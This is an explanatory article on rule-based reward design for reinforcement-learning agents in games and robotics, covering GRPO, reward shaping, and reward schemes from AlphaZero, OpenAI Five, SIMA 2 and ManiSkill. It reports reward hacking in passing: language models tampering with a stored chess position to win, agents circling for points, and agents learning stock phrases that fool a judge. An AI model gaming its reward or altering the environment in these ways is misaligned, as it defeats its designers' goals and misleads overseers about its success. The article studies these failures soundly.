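# Rule-based rewards for language and vision agents in games and robotics: how success is specified and where the rules stop working

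## What is a rule-based reward, and what does training do with it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program or a person scores the result with a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A rule-based reward is a scoring program made of explicit, hand-written conditions or formulas. It might give 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one, or 1 for a mouse click that lands on the right button. Researchers also call it a verifiable or programmatic reward. Engineers use these rewards to train game-playing programs, robots, and models that operate a computer by looking at its screen.

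Take a robot that has to push a box across a floor to a painted mark. The *agent* is the control software: it observes its surroundings through a camera, acts by driving the wheels, and observes again. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses each action, and the policy is what training changes. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting position until the box reaches the mark or time runs out. After every action the *reward function* gives a number. The *return* is the sum of those numbers over the episode, and training tries to make it as large as possible on average. Later rewards usually count for less, and a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

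$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots$$

Suppose the reward is 1 when the box reaches the mark and 0 at every other step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. A robot that gets there on its fifth action earns 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, while one that needs ten actions earns about 0.39, so discounting favours speed. With γ = 1 both robots earn 1, and a designer who wants a fast robot has to make the reward itself favour speed. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple rule of that kind, with +10 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. Without discounting, five actions then earn 6 and ten earn 1.

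The *intended goal* is what the designer wants, here the box on the mark, undamaged, and nobody injured. The reward function may capture only part of it.

### Rules and learned models, sparse and dense

The alternative to a rule is a *learned reward model*, a neural network trained or prompted to score behaviour. It can learn from expert demonstrations, or from pairs of attempts compared by people or, more recently, by vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text.

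In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one language model with both rule-based and learned rewards. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format so that a program could check it. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. Another rule scored the layout of the response, and DeepSeek added this score to the one for correctness. Creative writing has no comparable check, so for general requests DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness, on 66,000 pairs of responses, and another for safety, on 106,000 prompts with labelled responses. It did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs, and because retraining them takes computing time. Even for general requests, it used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the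 final training stage, because it found that longer exposure could lead to the same exploitation.

Rewards also differ in how often they arrive. A *sparse* reward comes only for the outcome, usually at the end of an attempt. A *dense* reward comes at every step and measures progress, such as how many centimetres closer to its target the last push brought a box. Agents that work on screens typically get sparse rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as +1 on completion and 0 for everything before it, in attempts of 50 to 200 steps. Training then has to judge up to 200 actions by one final number, even though most of the actions in a failed attempt may have been fine.

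### Which reward should the designer choose?

It seems natural that the best reward is the one that states the goal most directly. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that this can be false. They kept two things apart: a fitness function, which measures what the designer cares about over the agent's whole lifetime, and a reward function, which the agent learns from. The optimal reward is whichever one leads the agent, after it has learned, to the highest expected fitness. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, restated the problem for agents that follow instructions:

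$$R^{*} \in \arg\max_{R}\; S\big(L(E, R),\, I\big)$$

*E* is the environment, *L* is the learning algorithm, and *L(E, R)* is the policy that *L* produces when it trains in *E* on reward *R*. *S* scores how well that policy's behaviour fits the instruction *I*. *R* affects the score only through the policy, and the formula does not require *R* to resemble *I*.

Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions on an agent that lived on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness went up by one for each time step on which it was not hungry, which in practice meant one point per meal. Drinking earned nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink thirst came back with probability 0.1 at each step. Each reward function assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and the agent had a lifetime of 75,000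 steps to learn with it.

The most literal reward, positive for being fed and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect that the lack of negative numbers was to blame, since penalties make untried actions look better than tried ones. The best reward was -0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, -0.01 for being hungry alone, and between 0.5 and 1 for being fed. Every reward that beat the best one based only on food penalised thirst. The size of this penalty also mattered a good deal. Performance peaked when being thirsty as well as hungry lowered the reward by 0.04, and rewards that made drinking too attractive produced agents that did not eat often enough.

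A small penalty for thirst helps, even though only food counts, because the agent had just 75,000 steps of experience. The penalty saves it much of the work of learning that drinking now leads to more meals later. With unlimited experience, its learning algorithm would have found the best policy for whatever reward it received. Sorg, Singh and Lewis make the general point in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that when an agent is limited, its designer can benefit from giving it goals that differ from the designer's own.

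This seems to conflict with the standard advice to reward only the outcome, which is meant to prevent failures such as a chess program that earns points for captured pieces and learns to capture pieces and lose. Both can be right if someone measures the real outcome separately and uses that measure to choose among rewards. Singh and colleagues could do this because they had an exact fitness function and a world small enough for exhaustive search. The designer of a robot's reward usually has neither, and has to guess and revise.

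### How a score changes a policy

DeepSeek introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training algorithm, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and a *checker*, a program that tests whether an attempt completed the task, scores each one. GRPO calculates each attempt's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average score from the attempt's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes actions from attempts with a positive advantage more probable and actions from attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

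Suppose the robot attempts the box task five times and scores 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is √(0.4 × 0.6), or 0.49. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.4)/0.49 = +1.22, and each failure gets (0 − 0.4)/0.49 = −0.82. Every action within an attempt receives the same advantage, so if the robot approaches the box perfectly but fumbles the last push, the update discourages both the approach and the fumbled push. Only averaging over many groups of attempts separates the good actions from the bad ones.

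If all five attempts score the same, each score equals the average and the group teaches nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, made this exact for rewards of 0 and 1. When *k* of *G* attempts succeed, the update equals the contrast between the successful and the failed attempts, multiplied by the standard deviation √(k(G − k))/G. That multiplier is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous group. They call unanimous groups silent. If the policy succeeds with probability *p*, a group is silent with probability

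$$p^{G} + (1-p)^{G}$$

At a 2% success rate, the chance that all five attempts in a group fail is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, so only about one group in ten contains both a success and a failure. The other nine take just as much work to run but leave the policy unchanged. With 16 attempts per task, the number in *DeepSeek-R1*, the share of groups without both outcomes would fall to 72% at the same success rate, and with the 64 in *DeepSeekMath* it would fall to 27%. But running 64 attempts of up to 200 steps each on live software takes far more work than generating 64 short answers to a mathematics question, and larger groups don't help a policy that never succeeds.

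Silent groups are also common outside the worked example. Bay and Yearick used one mid-sized language model's solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent, some because the problem was too easy and some because it was too hard. At the start of training, a robot or screen agent mostly faces tasks that are too hard.

Designers therefore use *reward shaping*, which adds extra rewards to guide learning towards the outcome. Five failed pushes that leave the box 90, 80, 70, 60 and 40 centimetres from the mark all score 0 under the sparse rule. A rule that also rewards closeness gives them different scores, so the group provides a learning signal. Shaping can change which policy is best, although one family of shaping rewards provably avoids this.

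GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives tasks that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves more weight than they would otherwise have, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes. If one attempt in five succeeds, the standard deviation is 0.4 and that success gets an advantage of +2.0. If two succeed, each gets +1.22. Some researchers regard this weighting as a bias and drop the division. It may be useful for hard tasks, though. In a toy simulation by Bay and Yearick, the tasks that started out hardest reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it.

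The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) cites experiments in which random and even incorrect rewards improved some language models, including Qwen2.5-Math, much as correct rewards did. Better performance after training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the skill from the rule, unless the same model has also been trained on a meaningless reward for comparison.

### A wrong reward, and a wrong lesson from a right one

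*Reward hacking* means scoring highly on the reward function in a way that defeats the intended goal. If the rule for the box task checks only where the box ends up, a robot that throws the box onto the mark gets full reward.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines reward hacking using two reward functions. One represents the designer's true preferences, and the other, the proxy, is the rule that stands in for them. The pair is *hackable* if the two functions rank some two policies in opposite order. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, no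 such reversal is possible. An omission can therefore be harmless, but it rarely is. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the agent may follow any policy, including randomised ones, every pair is hackable unless one of the functions is constant or both rank all policies identically.

By that standard nearly every rule is hackable, so the label is of limited use to a designer. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) argues that knowing a pair is hackable does not establish whether training will produce a good or bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from how people choose proxies. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward across the behaviour of some starting policy, and hacking as optimisation that breaks this correlation and leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. This definition is closer to the problem designers face. For example,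 a rule about the box's final position works well on early attempts because the robot can barely push the box and cannot yet throw it.

*Goal misgeneralisation* is a different failure, in which the training reward was correct but the agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The best-known case comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An agent earned reward for collecting a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed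 it, steering skilfully around obstacles but collecting repeated penalties, even though it could observe its own reward. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Shah and colleagues count that as an ordinary loss of capability, because the behaviour no longer fits any goal.

Running the reward function on the bad behaviour is a practical way to tell the two failures apart. The robot that throws the box scores 1, so the rule is wrong and needs rewriting. A robot that trained with the mark always under the window might push the box there even when the mark is by the door. That scores 0, so the rule is right and the robot needs more varied training. Both failures can happen to one agent, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes, if the goal was imperfectly specified and the agent then generalises badly from it.

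### Why designers still write rules

Rules take little compute to run. Lee and colleagues trained their tabletop robots in 2,048 simulated environments at once, for 50 million steps per task. A few lines of arithmetic on the simulator's record of positions and contacts can be fast enough for training at this scale, whereas scoring every step with a large reward model takes a lot of compute.

Rules also give the same final state the same score every time. When DeepSeek built training data for its helpfulness model, it used another model to judge pairs of responses. The order of the responses affected the judgement, so DeepSeek had to collect four judgements of each pair, shuffling the order, and average them. Rules can also be read. When a policy does something odd, the designer can look in the code for the line that rewarded it, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network.

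The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rule-based checking as resistant to manipulation. That is fair when the rule compares a boxed numerical answer with the correct one, since there is little to exploit in that comparison. The claim is weaker for a physical or screen task, where the rule checks a few facts about the final state and many different behaviours can produce them. Hu and colleagues more cautiously treat verifiable rewards as easier to audit than preference labels, without assuming that these rewards are complete or impossible to game.

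## How is success turned into a reward in games?

In a game, much of the reward designer's work is already done. The rules define winning, the program that runs the game stores the exact position and score, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. With the box-pushing robot, someone has to decide how close to the mark the box must be, measure the distance, and carry the box back after every attempt.

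Designers have turned success in games into rewards in very different ways, mainly because a win can come too late or too rarely for an agent to learn from it.

### Win or loss in Go

AlphaGo, the program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate human experts and then improved by reinforcement learning. Its reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. AlphaZero (2017) skipped the imitation step and learned Go, chess and shogi entirely by playing against itself, with the same reward plus a 0 for a draw.

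A game of Go can last more than 200 moves, so a reward given only for the final result is very sparse. Self-play makes this reward workable because an agent playing a copy of itself wins about half its games, however badly it plays. It therefore gets a steady mix of successes and failures from the start of training, while a robot that succeeds in 2% of its attempts gets almost only failures.

AlphaZero also needed a way to get from one result to 200 moves. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, **p**, and a prediction *v* of the final result. Training minimises

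$$(z - v)^2 \;-\; \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here *z* is the actual result for the player whose turn it was, and **π** is the set of move probabilities that AlphaZero's search produced for the position. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. A position gets the label +1 if the player to move eventually wins and −1 if that player loses, even straight after a blunder by the winner. Over many games the errors average out, and *v* reflects how often a position leads to a win. The search uses *v* to find better moves, and the network learns to propose those moves.

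This reward depends only on who wins, not on the margin. When AlphaGo was ahead, it often gave up points to make its lead safer, since half a point is enough to win at Go. Some commentators mistook these moves for errors. A reward equal to the margin would carry more information per game, but it would encourage the agent to risk a sure win for a bigger one. The win-or-loss rule fits the goal exactly, provided that the agent can affect the board only through legal moves. Some language models told to win at chess have instead tampered with the stored position.

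### Points in Atari

Most Atari games award points during play, and DeepMind's agent DQN, which it presented in 2013 and extended to 49 games in 2015, learned from changes in the score. DeepMind wanted one set of training settings for all the games, but a rally in Pong is worth 1 point and a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man up to 1,600. Rewards of such different sizes produce updates of very different sizes. DeepMind therefore *clipped* the reward, cutting off anything outside the range from −1 to 1:

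$$r_t = \max\big(-1,\ \min(1,\ \text{score}_{t+1} - \text{score}_t)\big)$$

Clipping limits each change in score to between −1 and +1. Scores are whole numbers, so every gain becomes +1 and every loss becomes −1, whatever its size, and no change stays 0.

Clipping every positive reward to 1 loses no information in Pong, but it loses a lot in Ms. Pac-Man. A pellet there is worth 10 points, and the four ghosts a player can eat after one power pill are worth 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. Suppose one policy eats 50 pellets and no ghosts, and another eats 30 pellets and all four ghosts. The first scores 500 points and the second 3,300. After clipping, the first gets a reward of 50 and the second only 34, so training favors the policy with the much lower score. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable when they can rank two policies in opposite orders like this.

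DeepMind acknowledged that clipping could hurt performance. It clipped rewards only during training and evaluated the agent on the ordinary game score, so any harm from clipping showed up in the results. Its later agent R2D2 replaced clipping with a function close to a square root, which shrinks large values but still makes a ghost worth more than a pellet. Neither method helps when the score itself is a poor measure of playing well. In the boat racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent kept circling to collect points and never finished the race.

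### Weighted events in Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each control a "hero" and try to destroy the other team's base. OpenAI Five, a team of five agents, beat the reigning world champions in 2019. The goal was to win, but a match can last 45 minutes and involve thousands of decisions by each hero. OpenAI therefore also rewarded events that human players generally consider good. It listed the weights in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), and these are some of them:

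| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | +5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | +6 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | +2.25 to +4.5 | every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | +0.006 | the hero concerned |
| Gaining one unit of experience | +0.002 | the hero concerned |
| Dying | −1 | the hero concerned |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | the hero concerned |
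| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | the hero concerned |

The reward weights make sense only in combination. For example, OpenAI subtracted 0.6 for killing an enemy to bring down the total reward, because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which earn rewards of their own.

Some of the rewards are also nonlinear. Health has a weight of 2, and a hero with a fraction *x* of its full health has a health value of (*x* + 1 − (1 − *x*)⁴)/2. At half health this value is 0.72, so after weighting, losing the first half lowers the reward by 0.56 and losing the second half lowers it by 1.44. Health therefore matters more as the hero gets closer to death. OpenAI set this formula once and never tuned it.

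OpenAI then adjusted the rewards in several ways. It subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's reward, so that the rewards of all ten heroes sum to zero. Without this step, two opposing copies of the agent could both earn high rewards by collecting gold and never fighting.

To bring in the team, OpenAI mixed each hero's own reward ρᵢ with the team's average ρ̄, using a weight τ that it called team spirit:

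$$r_i = (1 - \tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

Suppose one hero gains 500 gold, for a reward of 3, while its four teammates earn nothing, so the team average is 0.6. With τ = 0, the hero keeps all 3. With τ = 0.5, it gets 1.8 and each teammate gets 0.3. With τ = 1, all five get 0.6. Only τ = 1 matches the real aim, the success of the whole team, but it makes each hero's reward depend mostly on what the other four did, which is hard for a beginner to learn from. OpenAI found that a lower τ gave clearer feedback early in training, while the heroes were still learning to fight.

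Finally, OpenAI adjusted the rewards for time. Heroes grow so powerful that late events would otherwise outweigh early ones, so OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. Without this decay, destroying a barracks would earn 6, more than the 5 for winning the match, but after 30 minutes it earns 6 × 0.6³, or about 1.3.

In a small experiment, OpenAI switched off the rewards for intermediate events, and to its surprise the agents still learned to beat a hand-coded opponent consistently. They needed much more experience, and they seemed weaker in the opening but good at coordinating fights near the end. So the event rewards mainly sped up learning, at least up to the level of that opponent. The experiment didn't test whether a reward for winning alone could have produced a champion-level team, which would take far more compute to find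 out. OpenAI also conceded that its reward weights fall outside the proof that some shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

### One move at a time: ViGaL

AlphaZero and OpenAI Five started from random networks and learned one kind of game. Since 2025, several groups have instead trained vision-language models, which start with considerable knowledge of images and games and choose each move by writing it as text. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) notes that the older methods don't transfer easily because an agent that acts by writing text has an enormous number of possible actions.

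Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, avoided much of the difficulty by rewarding single answers. Their method, ViGaL, trains a model with 7 billion parameters on two games. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10 × 10 board, and a snake dies if it hits a wall, the other snake or itself. The model sees a picture and a text description of the board and has to name the best next move and the worst. In Rotation, it sees two views of an object and has to say whether the object has turned by 90° or 180°. The reward is the same for both:

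$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The format reward adds 0.1 if the response puts its reasoning and answers between the right tags, and 0 otherwise. Xie and colleagues chose a simple rule over a learned reward model "to avoid reward hacking" and to help the model learn the games effectively.

How much the 0.1 format reward matters depends on the training algorithm. Suppose four answers are all wrong but one has the right format. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives that answer an advantage of +1.73, the same as a single correct answer among four would get if format were not rewarded. Xie and colleagues used a related algorithm, RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers and does not divide by the group's spread. The well-formatted answer then gets an advantage of only +0.1,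 so format remains a minor factor.

ViGaL rewards the model for choosing the best next move in Snake, rather than for winning the game. A small game-playing network generated 36,000 board positions in advance, and the model answers questions about them one at a time. The prompt defines the best move as the one that gets closest to an apple without dying. This is sensible but short-sighted, since the nearest apple may lie in a dead end. The rule still seems to be a fair stand-in for winning. In full games, the trained model beat the original in nine matches out of ten and larger models in six to eight out of ten, although six wins in ten is weak evidence of being better. On Rotation, the untrained model answered 47.4% of questions correctly, no better than a coin toss, and the trained model answered 71.9% correctly.

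Asking for the worst move as well as the best raised average scores on later mathematics and reasoning tests by about two points. Training on random labels left the average at 49.4%, against 49.1% for the untrained model, so the gains here came from what the rule rewarded.

### Whole games, and credit for single moves

When a model plays a whole game, training must again work out how much each turn contributed to the result. A designer can give each turn's reward immediately or add the rewards up and give the total at the end. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) notes that both give the same return. The model learns different things from them, because a total given at the end doesn't show how much each turn earned.

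A small penalty per step doesn't solve this. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. Some versions subtract 0.1 for each step, so failed attempts of different lengths get different returns, which GRPO can compare. *PIVOT* (2026) argues that these differences reflect only length and don't identify the turn that made the task unrecoverable. If every attempt in a group fails, one that falls into a hole after three steps scores −0.3 and one that explores for ten steps scores −1.0, so the update favours falling in quickly.

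The more successful systems train a second network, a *critic*, to predict the return from the current position. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, used one to train a 3-billion-parameter model on games including FrozenLake and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The task reward is all or nothing, for example 10 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. The critic's prediction *V* then gives each turn *t* an advantage:

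$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$$

The first formula measures how much the agent's prospects improved or worsened during the turn. The second adds a share of what happened later, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of that share. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 6 and the agent then pushes a box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. If the critic has learned that a box can't be moved out of a corner, its prediction drops to 0 and δ is −6 for that turn (with γ = 1), even if the agent keeps moving around for another 20 turns. A similar calculation passes the turn's advantage back through the words that the model wrote in that turn.

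Combining this two-level method with a reward from a language model that judged how accurately the agent described the board raised success from 61% to 79% on Sokoban and from 71% to 74% on FrozenLake. GRPO reached 20% and 57%. Because the judged reward was also added, the gain isn't due to better credit assignment alone. Without this reward, the two-level method brought large but inconsistent improvements. With it, some agents learned stock phrases that satisfied the judge whatever the board looked like.

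Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Odysseus*, took on a longer game, Super Mario Land, which needs more than 100 turns. The agent sees only the current screen, but the reward program reads Mario's horizontal position *x* from the game's memory and pays for forward movement:

$$r_t = x_{t+1} - x_t$$

Without discounting, these dense rewards add up to the distance between Mario's first and last positions, because the intermediate positions cancel. Shi and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95, so progress 20 turns ahead counts for about 36% of its value.

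Shi and colleagues use a small image network as the critic, which needs much less compute than a second language model. The advantage of a turn is the discounted progress that followed it minus the progress that the critic predicted from that screen. If the critic predicts 100 and a well-timed jump leads to 150, the jump's advantage is +50 before scaling. They set negative advantages to zero because they found that these could destabilise training, so the model learns only from turns that went better than the critic predicted.

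The paper compared seven training methods on one stretch of the first level, which opens with a tall pipe and two approaching enemies. The methods with a critic did far better than those without. Of the methods without one, only GRPO with a single total reward for the whole attempt improved noticeably. Giving GRPO a separate reward for every turn didn't help. That version adds up later progress but has no prediction to compare it with, so it can't distinguish a good move from an easy stretch of the level.

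After training on five levels, the model covered an average distance of 1,512 out of a possible 2,316, compared with 270 before training and 513 for the best of the other models tested. Distance is both the training reward and the measure of success. The prompt also includes instructions to collect coins and power-ups when it is safe and eventually to rescue Princess Daisy, but the formula rewards none of this. The omission does little harm in a game that runs from left to right, but the same formula would penalise the correct move in a level that required doubling back.

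### Where the game's own rules stop

Even a clear objective can leave out things that matter to a game's designers. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* describes agents that took the shortest path to a goal and scraped along the walls, which looks wrong for a game character. When the penalty for being near walls was too heavy, the agent went to the point farthest from any wall and stayed there. A reward model then learned from a designer's choices of the better-looking clip in each pair. About 50 comparisons were enough in this simple setting.

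The problem is larger in Minecraft, because players set most of their own goals. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) sorts Minecraft tasks by whether a program can check them. Each of its 1,581 *programmatic* tasks, such as finding the materials for a gold pickaxe and crafting it, has a function that reads the state of the world and returns 1 or 0. The 1,560 *creative* tasks, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside, have no such function. A program can detect the zombie, but nobody has written the condition for "haunted". The benchmark also lists defeating the Ender Dragon, the closest thing Minecraft has to winning, as a separate task.

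An agent may fail to learn a task even when a rule can check whether it succeeded. On four tasks with cows and sheep, agents that received only a final reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure succeeded at most 0.3% of the time, while agents given hand-written dense rewards succeeded 42% to 63% of the time. Dense rewards take a lot of work to write, so Fan and colleagues supplied them for only a small subset of their tasks.

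For everything else, Fan and colleagues trained MineCLIP, a model that learned from narrated YouTube videos to score how well 16 frames of play match a phrase. Agents trained with MineCLIP as the reward succeeded more often than those trained with the hand-written reward at hunting cows (84% against 48%), but much less often at shearing sheep (12% against 52%). Success rates on creative tasks were high, including 98% for laying a carpet, but MineCLIP was also used to judge success on those tasks. Fan and colleagues report that its judgments agreed well with human judgments on the tasks where they compared the two. *MCU* (2023), a later framework for testing Minecraft agents, criticizes MineDojo, saying that only programmatic tasks with a clear reward signal can be run in it.

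*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini model that plays many 3D games through the screen, keyboard and mouse. Its main reinforcement learning uses rules. Each training task combines a saved game state, an instruction and a function that verifies success. Commercial games rarely expose their internal state, so for tests in these games the team wrote programs that read on-screen text, look at pixel colours or check which keys the agent pressed. In many of these tests, the text has to stay visible for several seconds so that an agent can't pass by flicking through a menu. Where no such program was practical, five people watched each video and judged whether the agent had succeeded.

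To train the agent in a game that had no hand-written checks, the team used Gemini in two further roles. One copy generates tasks, and another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, using a written rubric that covers both completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The team adjusted the rubric until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos. In ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on, the agent at first passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, it passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players.

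The same reward model produced both the training scores and the final scores, so some of this gain may come from learning what the model scores highly rather than from playing better. Stronger evidence comes from a separate test in which people instructed the agent step by step through ASKA's sequence of technologies. The self-trained version got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour. *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset* (2026) reports preliminary success with a similar approach, in which a vision-language model labels game recordings with rewards and training needs no access to the game's engine. Some labelled events were so rare that the training data was unbalanced.

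A program with access to the game's state could check the ASKA tasks that the SIMA Team describes, such as gathering berries, sleeping in a shelter and opening a menu. Using Gemini as the judge saved the work of writing those checks. A model that scores videos against a sentence could in principle also judge tasks for which nobody knows how to write a check, such as building a haunted house, but the ASKA tasks don't test whether Gemini can do this.

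## How is a reward written for a robot?

A robot's surroundings don't provide a score, so the designer first has to write a test for success. If the robot has to move an object, the test usually sets a maximum distance between the object and its target. It may also check for contact, such as both fingers pressing on the object, and it may require everything to be still. Without that last condition, a robot could pass the test by throwing the object through the target.

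The designer also has to choose the thresholds for success. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) presented simulated tasks from OpenAI. In three of them, a Fetch robot arm has to move an object to within 5 cm of its target. In others, a five-fingered hand has to bring a block within 1 cm of its target position and 0.1 radians (about 6°) of its target angle. For a pen, which easily falls or gets stuck between the fingers, the position threshold is 5 cm. *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning* (2021) used a real arm and hand, and counted an object as lifted at a height of 10 cm because of the size of the arena. Thresholds like these can depend on how hard the object is to handle or how much room the robot has, as well as on how precisely the object needs to be placed.

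### Rewarding only success

The simplest reward uses the success test and nothing else. For the Fetch arm it is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the object is within 5 cm of the target} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An attempt lasts 50 actions, or two seconds of simulated time. A robot that gets the box to the target in 20 actions and leaves it there scores −20, and one that takes 40 actions scores −40, so the rule favours speed. Every failed attempt scores −50, whether the robot nearly succeeded or never touched the box.

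An untrained robot rarely moves a box to a target by chance, because the task takes several movements in the right order. Suppose random movements bring the open gripper around the box in one attempt out of 20, the gripper then closes at the right moment one time in 20, and the arm then carries the box to the target one time in 50. The robot would succeed about once in 20,000 attempts. Plappert and colleagues gave each agent 95,000 attempts at the pick-and-place task, enough for about five successes at this rate.

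Designers can make a robot more likely to succeed by chance. In earlier work, OpenAI started some attempts with the box already in the gripper. Plappert and colleagues found this unnecessary if the target was sometimes in the air and sometimes on the table, where a push can be enough.

*Hindsight experience replay* lets a robot learn from failed attempts by changing the target afterwards. If the robot pushes a box to the wrong place, the algorithm recalculates the rewards as if that place had been the target, and the attempt becomes a successful example of getting a box there. This requires a reward function that the program can run again with a different target.

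With hindsight replay, agents did much better on every task except the easiest, and they did best with the sparse reward. Without it, a dense reward based on distance was usually easier to learn from, but on the hand tasks the agents often learned nothing with either reward. Plappert and colleagues suggest two reasons why the sparse reward worked better with replay. First, the critic, the network that predicts future reward, only has to distinguish success from failure, which is simpler than predicting distances and angles. Second, a dense reward pushes the agent towards one strategy. A hand may need to grip a block better before turning it, but a reward for turning encourages it to start turning at once.

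### A dense reward for picking up a cube

Many designers avoid that last problem by rewarding the stages of a task in order. ManiSkill, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, includes one in which an arm picks up a cube and moves it to a target. In ManiSkill's source code for pick_cube, the robot succeeds when the cube is within a set distance of the target, 2.5 cm for the standard arm, and no joint of the arm is turning faster than 0.2 radians per second. Until then, it gets a dense reward at every step:

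$$r = \underbrace{1-\tanh(5d_1)}_{\text{reaching}} \;+\; \underbrace{g}_{\text{grasping}} \;+\; \underbrace{g\,\big(1-\tanh(5d_2)\big)}_{\text{placing}} \;+\; \underbrace{s\,\big(1-\tanh(5v)\big)}_{\text{stillness}}$$

Here *d*₁ is the distance from the gripper to the cube in metres and *d*₂ is the distance from the cube to the target. The switch *g* is 1 if the gripper is holding the cube and 0 otherwise, *s* is 1 if the cube is close enough to the target, and *v* is the combined speed of the arm's joints. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so each distance term is 1 at zero distance and shrinks towards 0 as the distance grows. When the robot succeeds, a reward of 5 replaces the whole sum.

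| Situation | Reaching | Grasping | Placing | Stillness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper 10 cm from the cube | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Holding the cube 20 cm from the target | 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 2.24 |
| Holding it 2 cm from the target, one joint turning at 0.25 radians per second | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 3.05 |
| Same position, arm still | – | – | – | – | 5 |

The switch *g* keeps the stages in order by withholding the placing reward until the robot has gripped the cube. The robot also loses more than a point if it lets go early. Without the switch, it could earn placing reward by pushing the cube along the table, and if the target were in the air, it might learn to leave the cube below it. Terms like these can still change which behaviour scores highest, unless they take a form called potential-based shaping.

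The success test itself doesn't require a grasp. If the target is low enough, the robot can pass by pushing the cube there and holding still. The test checks the arm's speed but not the cube's, so if the arm is still, a sliding cube would pass while it was close enough to the target.

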